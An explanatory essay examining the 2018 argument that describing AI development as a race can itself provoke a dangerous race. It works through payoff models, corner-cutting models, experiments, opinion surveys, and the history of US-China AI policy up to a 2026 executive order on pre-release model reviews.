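# How race rhetoric can itself cause a dangerous AI race

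## The 2018 argument that talk of an AI race is itself a risk

Politicians, executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that one country or company will win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), University of Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this description is itself dangerous. People who believe they are in a race may start racing, even if nobody was racing before, and may drop safety work and cooperation to go faster.

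### The setting in 2017

The paper is dated 15 November 2017. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, had published a plan to make China the world's leader in AI by 2030. A few weeks later, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". People quoted the line even though Russia's AI industry was modest. Paul Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* (2019), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that within two years Putin's view had become commonplace in the world's capitals and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

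In *AGI*, the slides of a later talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) set Putin's sentence beside China's stated aim of a "first-mover advantage". Putin was making a prediction about power, while the State Council was setting a dated industrial target. But an official in Washington who read the two together could easily conclude that a contest for world power had begun and that the other side was already acting.

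Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which warns about competition in AI. Cave was executive director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh held the same post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to the survival of humanity. Their paper shared the best paper award at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society held in New Orleans in February 2018. The Partnership on AI, an association of leading AI firms, sponsored the award, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018). Google, Amazon and China's Baidu, which compete with each other in AI, are among the members listed in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), a review of 21 sets of ethics guidelines.

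### A race and the talk of one

The argument depends on distinguishing the race narrative from an actual race. The race narrative is the description of AI development as a contest that one country or company will win, and race rhetoric is the use of that narrative in public argument. In an actual race, rivals speed up AI development mainly to get ahead of each other. A minister who tells parliament that the country is losing the AI race, in the hope of more money for universities, is using the narrative, but if no laboratory works faster or tests less as a result, there is still no race. Two governments could also race in secret, without any race rhetoric.

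Ordinary competition makes it harder to say what counts as an AI race. In his slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh lists national strategies, the hunt for research talent, business applications and emerging markets as areas of competition, and grants that competition can drive innovation. A firm that outbids another for a good researcher is competing, but may have no wish to dominate anyone. Part of the trouble with the word "race" is that it fits that firm as well as it fits a state seeking military supremacy.

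The narrative draws its force from the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in a 2014 book for advantages that would allow "complete world domination". People who expect AI to confer such a lead usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Whether either could give one superpower control over the rest is an open question. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the case for racing depends on the premise that it could, and tends to hide that premise. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the looser phrase "strategic advantage".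 They had noticed race rhetoric in military settings and well outside them.

Talk of a race can cause one through a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase in 1948, explained it with a bank run. Depositors hear that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Suppose one government wrongly believes another is rushing to build AGI, so it raises spending and loosens its rules. The second government sees this, becomes alarmed and does the same. The first government's belief is now true, and its officials can point to the rival's programme as proof that they were right from the start. Later observers see a race but very little evidence of how it began. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology had the same worry in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's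 *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

### The dangers of talk alone

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort the dangers by stage. Some arise from the race narrative, even if no one seriously pursues a race. Others arise from an actual race, regardless of who ends up ahead. The last arises if someone wins.

Talk of a race can by itself reduce public deliberation, because it makes speed seem most important. If members of a parliament think of AI as a race, they may see a debate over whether courts or hospitals should automate certain decisions at all as a delay that helps a rival. Anyone who asks for the debate then has to explain why losing would be acceptable. Chatham House (2023), the London institute for international affairs, later described the same effect, writing that the assumption of a race "leaves little breathing room" for anyone who questions the race itself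 or asks whether a particular way of winning it would be good for everyone. It also observed that governments often check their progress in indexes that rank states against one another. Because a ranking always puts someone ahead, it can confirm the impression of a race regardless of what the states on it are trying to do.

Race rhetoric also discourages cooperation. If a rival's gain is your loss, sharing a safety technique or agreeing on a common standard looks like helping the opponent. Hagendorff, who took the distinction between the race narrative and an actual race from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, added that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe makes fear of being inferior a main motive for research. In his account, people begin to think in national teams and treat competitors as enemies, or at least as threats.

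The argument rests on plausible reasoning about how people behave once they see themselves as contestants, but it has become firmer in the retelling. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "potential risks". A year later, Hagendorff wrote that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", reduces the likelihood of technical precautions, cooperation and dialogue, but he gave no new evidence that the narrative alone has this effect. Race talk may well make cooperation harder, but it does not rule it out. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties and worked together against smallpox during decades when their leaders often spoke of rivalry.

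### What an actual race adds

The best-known danger of an actual race is corner-cutting, which means skipping or shortening safety work to move faster. A company that spends three months testing a system delays its release by three months. If a rival skips the tests, the careful company must accept second place or skip them too, so the least careful competitor tends to set the pace. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh extend the point from safety to governance. Outside reviews, disclosure and new regulation also take time, so a government that thinks its companies are in a race has a reason not to impose them.

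This argument was already in circulation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong and colleagues with a version from 2016. It defines racing partly as the willingness to give up some safety for a competitive edge. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also took part in a workshop on the subject. The workshop report, by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the AI company GoodAI, begins with the worry that developers may ignore or underestimate safety procedures to deploy the technology sooner.

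It is less obvious why a developer would trade safety for speed, since an unsafe system can hurt its maker too. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, that racing ahead at the expense of safety makes sense only if you think the benefits will go disproportionately to you. Greene called this selfishness, which seems too simple. A laboratory may sincerely believe that its rival is more reckless, and cut corners in what it takes to be everybody's interest. In either case, the developer has to believe that it matters enormously who comes first, and the race narrative spreads that belief.

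The other danger of an actual race is conflict started by the losing side. A state may think that its adversary is months away from a decisive strategic advantage. If it waits, it may never again be able to resist, but it still has a chance if it attacks now with sabotage or missiles. Later evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which players act as states and companies developing AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by people who ran the game, reports that even very strong safety efforts frequently failed because states that were behind started a conflict to prevent an adversary from locking in its hegemony and values.

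Better engineering would not have saved those players, which suggests that AI risk is not purely a technical problem. The result also matters for the argument about race rhetoric. A state that is behind acts on what it believes the technology will do, so a false belief that it gives a decisive advantage could start a war as easily as a true one. However, the game was designed around a transformative prize. The players' choices show that people in that position readily see reasons for a pre-emptive attack, but they give little idea of how often real governments would act on those reasons.

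### The danger of somebody winning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat winning the race as a separate danger. Even a race that ended without an accident or a war could leave one group with so much power that nobody else could check it. The GoodAI workshop had named a milder form of this as its other pitfall, that most people would have no share in the technology's benefits.

The Intelligence Rising games bear on a common defence of racing, that a race is acceptable as long as the right side wins. Players portrayed China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States, and when China "won", safety risks had often fallen as low as they could. The winning system then promoted Chinese values. An American player might well call that a catastrophe even if the system were perfectly safe, and a Chinese player might say the same of an American victory.

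The 2018 argument warns that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, but that claim is also what makes racing attractive. Anyone convinced by the warning has a motive to come first, while someone who doubts that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage has less reason to fear the winner or to hurry.

### Limits of the argument

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's five-page paper offers arguments about incentives and behaviour but no measurements, and some of its space goes to what researchers could do and other ways to frame AI development. *Mainframes*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an idea of what measurement would involve. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for passages that describe AI development as a race, in terms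 such as an "arms race", a new Cold War or a "Sputnik moment". Counts like these can track how common the frame is, but they can't establish that it led anyone to skip a safety test, which is the harder part of the claim.

In the abstract, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also concede that race rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", as companies were fighting over a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals. The case therefore differs from Merton's example of a bank that was sound until a rumour started, because some rivalry already existed. It is easier to defend the claim that talk makes an existing rivalry faster and harsher than the claim that talk creates a race from nothing. But the more modest claim is harder to test, because it depends on how the rivals would have behaved if everyone had spoken differently. A sceptic can also argue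 that people talk about a race because they see one, though talk could be both a cause and an effect of the rivalry.

The paper leaves open whether talk can start a race and whether it has already done so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still presents the first as a possibility, saying that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since worked on the second question as a co-author of the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

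## How belief in a race changes what rivals do

Whether talk can start a race depends on what each side wants and what it expects the other to do. Game theorists study such situations using payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The first example below uses invented payoffs to show at what point a change in a player's beliefs changes its behaviour.

### When talk can start a race

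Suppose two governments each choose between racing to AGI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. A government that races alone gets 3, because it gets there first, but with a rushed, less safe system. If both race, each gets 2, and a government that holds back while the other races gets 0. In this game, called an assurance game or stag hunt, each government does best by holding back if it expects the other to do so, but by racing if it expects the other to race, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

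Neither government can see the other's plans, so each has to guess. Let p be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will race. Its expected payoff is 4(1 − p) if it holds back and 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, if it races. The two are equal when p is one third, and racing has the higher expected payoff when p is above that.

If each government initially puts the probability p that its rival will race at 0.2, holding back has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. Then a year of speeches and headlines about the AI race raises p to 0.4. The technology and what the rival wants haven't changed, but holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both governments race, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. The race is harder to stop than to start, because a government that now expects its rival to race would get 0 by stopping alone.

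By the same arithmetic, rhetoric matters only if it pushes at least one government across the threshold. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.25, both sides still hold back, and if it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, both were already racing. Only one government has to cross the threshold, because if the second sees the first racing, its best reply is to race too and get 2 instead of 0. A speech meant for voters at home can therefore start a race even if nobody in the other country believed it.

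Talk can also change what people think the prize is worth. Suppose officials come to believe that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and this raises the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 5. Racing now has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, at 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if it races. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so even a government that fully trusted its rival would race, though both sides would prefer mutual restraint.

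Smaller changes in a government's views also matter. If racing alone is worth 3.5, the threshold drops from one third to one fifth. Fear of the other side's victory also lowers the threshold. If a government expects the winner to dominate it, and so values holding back alone at −4 instead of 0, it will race once p exceeds one seventh. A politician who warns that the rival is racing and that the winner will take everything can both raise p and, by changing the payoffs, lower the threshold.

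### If racing always pays

Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma from the start. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, opposes racing but sets out this view with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so its beliefs about its rival don't affect its choice. This is a serious objection to the idea that talk starts races, because if the advocates are right about the payoffs, governments that understood their own interests would race without any talk of a race.

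Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that one side can influence whether the other races. A government that races gives its rival a reason to fear falling behind and may falsely convince it that mutual restraint was never feasible. A government that holds back can still try deterrence or offer cooperation. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that would race no matter what, because they think no real opponent is like that.

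The reply works only if your choice strongly influences your rival's. With the pro-racing payoffs, if the rival will race with probability 0.9 when you race but only 0.1 when you hold back, the expected payoff is 2.7 for holding back and 2.2 for racing, so restraint is better even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected payoff is 2.1 for holding back and 2.6 for racing, so racing is better, as its advocates claim. Nobody knows which pair of probabilities is closer to the truth for Washington and Beijing. But the reply restores a role for rhetoric, because anyone who calls the race inevitable is assuming that this influence is zero.

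Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the payoffs. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The result is an assurance game. With these payoffs, a government should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above two thirds.

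| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Racing is better when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | above 1/3 |
| Illustration, after talk of a decisive advantage | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | anything |
| Pro-racing view in *Against racing to AGI* | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | anything |
| Final view in *Against racing to AGI* | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 2/3 |

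They warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers, so the two thirds is not an estimate. The last step is the questionable one. Before it, mutual restraint and racing alone were both worth 3, so even the slightest chance that the rival would race made racing the better choice. A reader who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate on AI therefore has little reason to accept the final row.

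### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's weapons before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap". The gap was actually in America's favour. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a comparable force. So a false belief can take hold among well-informed people, and a real build-up can follow. It is much less clear whether the belief caused the build-up. President Eisenhower, who doubted the gap, had already started the Minuteman programme,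 Kennedy's officials settled on 1,000 missiles when they already knew the Soviet Union was not ahead, and the two countries were already bitter rivals. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI development does not yet have the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, so it may be easier to observe.

### Why racers cut corners

A developer that has decided to race still has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that decision. Each team gets a random capability level between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

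A careful team can therefore lose to a less capable one. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. A rival with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.4 and wins, which makes the chance of disaster 60%.

How much teams skimp on safety depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In their model, success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

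Race rhetoric most naturally enters the model through enmity, which is how much each team hates the idea of the other winning. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and the maximum capability is 1. At an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If enmity rises to 1 while their technology stays the same, both halve their safety and the chance of disaster is 50%.

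Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is one third if each team knows only its own capability, and five twelfths if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. A team that knows no capabilities cannot tell whether the cut would decide the race, though it knows that the cut would make a victory more dangerous.

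When all capabilities are public, the leader can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up. At an enmity of 1, it lowers its safety until a rival with no precautions could not overtake it. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore settles for a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Total ignorance is the safest condition in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

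That seems to clash with the missile gap, where better intelligence exposed a false alarm, but all the information in the model is accurate, while race rhetoric may not be. Suppose the leader is 0.9 ahead but has heard so much about a neck-and-neck race that it believes the lead is 0.3. By the same logic, it would accept a 70% chance of disaster instead of 10%. This extends the model beyond what Armstrong and colleagues did, but it suggests that the harm comes from believing the rival is close, whether or not it is. Good intelligence would then help a leader whose fear is exaggerated and harm one whose fear is justified.

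A large gap in the model is that it can't show how a race begins, because the teams choose how to race but never whether to. Later models share this limitation. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues let players advance over many rounds, with unsafe development moving faster but risking a setback that wipes out the player's gains. They found a problem only in a middle range of setback risks, which they call the dilemma zone. When a big prize is close and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from about 33% to 78%. Everyone there would do better with safe development, but unsafe development spreads because players copy whoever is doing well. Below the zone, everyone does better by taking the risk, and above it, safe development prevails without intervention.

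A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), opens with the warning that belief in the race narrative, "whether real or not", may lead people to cut corners. This warning is a reason for building the model, but the equations have no term for that belief, so the results can't show whether it has this effect.

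### People in a laboratory race

People playing AI developers sometimes behave as these models predict. In some of the Intelligence Rising games, firms in a race ignored or minimised safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* also reports that races between companies arose especially when states left the companies alone and ignored the risks. The games were free-form and had no comparison group.

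Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a controlled online experiment. They paired up participants, who each played a company in a technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize much larger than the payment for any round.

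The reason to play safe was that a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The results did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data. They expected safer play with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found practically no difference. A participant's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The researchers added the 10% group later, after behaviour had not matched their model. The similar results at 60% and 90% also fit poorly with the 2019 model, since 60% falls inside its dilemma zone and 90% falls where safety should prevail.

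In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, participants were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.64 in the two fullest models, so the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high. A player who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. This association may not be an effect of the rival's last move, because every move in such a game depends on everything that came before it. When Fernández Domingos and Han let the general level of unsafe play vary between pairs, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the association seems to arise because some pairs were more reckless than others.

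The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often after a round in which both had played safe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest models. After playing unsafe themselves, however, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again.

The experiment's main limitation is that it varied the risk but gave every participant a rival, a prize and the same description of a race. The results give some support to the last link in the chain, that people who see a rival cut corners become more willing to do so themselves, but they don't show whether hearing about a race makes anyone start one. Testing that would require giving two groups the same rules and payoffs and telling only one of them that it was in a race.

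### What race framing does to opinion

Survey researchers have come closer to testing the effect of race rhetoric itself. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults for *Artificial intelligence*. One chapter, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment with messages about an arms race. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, along with either a quotation from Elon Musk or an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking. All then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China.

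Only the Musk version changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. The experiment can't show that race rhetoric is harmless, because Zhang and Dafoe had told every respondent, including the control group, that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". It compares only the effects of further messages on people who had already heard about a race. Even the warning's effect is somewhat uncertain, since the Hawking version contained much the same warning and did not change opinion.

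Many respondents also saw no contradiction in wanting both military investment and cooperation, although race rhetoric presents them as a choice. Their answers on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. In the illustration above, a government either races or holds back. Real voters can ask for both more weapons and a treaty, so politicians have more options than the model allows.

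Other surveys change what people believe about the rival, which is p in the illustration. *AI on the Battlefield* reports that in an experiment with 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. A theory based on fear does not easily explain why news about allies would matter too. Perhaps some respondents took the news as a sign that such weapons were becoming normal.

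Opinion polls have also found for years that more people support AI weapons when rivals are developing them. In 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that 30% of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were already doing so. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, support for developing autonomous AI weapons was 39%, but 53% if other countries developed them first, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Each poll compared answers to two questions and was not an experiment. Both also asked about weapons, where a rival's progress is an obvious threat, and people may react differently to news that a Chinese company has a better chatbot.

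Voters do not set AI policy directly, so legislators' reactions matter more. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI, randomly assigning which version each received. Some versions told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China, or one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators who received a story engaged about 30% more than those who received only basic information about the organisation behind the email. But in both parties, economic and geopolitical messages attracted no more interest than messages about ethics and social harm. The study measured clicks, webinar registrations and attendance, but not whether the China story made any legislators want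 faster AI development or weaker rules.

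## What the US-China race narrative has done in policy

The best evidence of what race rhetoric does inside a government is the record of decisions that American officials and executives explained by pointing to China, because surveys and experiments can't show this. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied this record in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and Liu set out much of the history in Transformer. They argue that technology companies have used the race narrative to win contracts, investment and lighter regulation. Someone who thought the race was real would tell the same history differently.

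### From a race to AGI to a race for markets

American fears of losing to China date from the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the government and warned American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

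Mark Zuckerberg used China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that restricting uses such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same fear to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The warnings may have contributed to this spending, but military planners could also have been responding directly to China's AI plan.

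Under President Biden, the narrative became mainly about AGI. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, the idea spread among officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. The purpose of export controls was now to stop China from building AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts.

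The first AI chip export controls came before ChatGPT, so fears that spread after its release can't explain them. Liu traces these controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Some of the think tanks that shaped the policy received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

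The Trump administration still described AI as a race with China but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, the administration's AI czar until March 2026, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips to China can help the United States win, because Chinese AI systems then depend on American hardware. Nvidia, which sells the chips, took a similar view. Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine of political economy, links the change to American technology companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under the export controls. The administration later let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that the United States has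 not consistently acted like a country in a race.

Two administrations therefore used the same race narrative to defend opposite policies on chips, so it is hard to say that the narrative caused either one. Both used it as a reason the public would accept. Which policy they chose depended more on how soon officials expected AGI and which companies they listened to.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception to the pattern of companies citing China to get rules removed. It is only partial because the regulation Anthropic supports, tighter export controls on chips, also holds back its Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for those controls by warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Liu contrasts Anthropic with the companies that lobbied to sell more abroad.

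### Race talk against safety rules

People have used the race narrative more consistently on domestic regulation, mostly to argue for less of it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and write the rules later. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style rules. OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic also asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful systems quickly.

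Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulating to win the race makes sense only if it produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. His strongest evidence concerns how long leads last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

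A slim lead can also be a reason to hurry. If a rival is four months behind, a three-month delay uses up most of the lead, so anyone who thinks being first is vital will resist the delay more strongly. Abiri's figures are an argument against deregulation only if a lead of a few months is worth little. His claim that good rules can help innovation has weaker support, because much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation.

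Even a real arms race does not force a country to give up safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis for nuclear technology during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies. They say that AI developers now use talk of an arms race to justify abandoning such standards in military AI.

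In 2024, opponents used the race argument against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The website may have helped to create opposition, but the legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

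The race argument failed more plainly in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the president gave the US lead over China as his reason for not acting. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because of its strong hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). With this in the background, the White House drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The agencies would look for dangerous capabilities and try to fix weaknesses before hackers or foreign governments found them.

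Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, and some executives were already on their way to Washington. According to The Decoder, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his post, called Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning to warn that the reviews could slow AI development. Musk had supported SB 1047 two years earlier. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to begin. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reported another explanation from people with knowledge of the matter, who said that several chief executives could not attend.

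The industry was divided over the order. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported it, while its opponents found allies among officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Semafor also reported a concern unrelated to China, that new rules could hurt the momentum of an industry already held back by supply shortages and slow energy projects.

The order was back within two weeks. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that their models were becoming too powerful for it to put off an order forever. Trump approved a new version on 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next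 day. Anthropic welcomed the order.

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The section on these reviews does not authorise a compulsory licence. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Its opening attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. WIRED found few substantive changes from the version that Trump had rejected, apart from the shorter review.

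At most, the race argument delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the maximum review by 60 days. It may have had less effect than that, because WIRED's sources say that Sacks and the companies complained that 90 days was too burdensome for a fast-changing industry, an objection that doesn't depend on competition with China. The first version also seems unlikely to have ended the United States' lead, because companies could have declined to take part, and a laboratory waiting to release one model can keep working on the next. A different national security argument prevailed in the end, which was that criminals or hostile states could use such models to attack American infrastructure.

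### What China was aiming for

The race narrative is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if China was not already racing and began to race because the narrative changed American policy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he first circulated in 2025, that China was not racing. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Later that year, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI was between American companies. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

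Chinese policy documents largely support them. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, is meant to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed every industry but gave no country control over the rest. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention "general artificial intelligence", but only to state that China will explore paths for developing it. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

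There is also evidence of rivalry, beginning with the 2017 plan. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (translation quoted by Abiri). Abiri thinks Beijing makes its own version of the Regulation Sacrifice. Its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept strict controls on content. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of these stronger ones.

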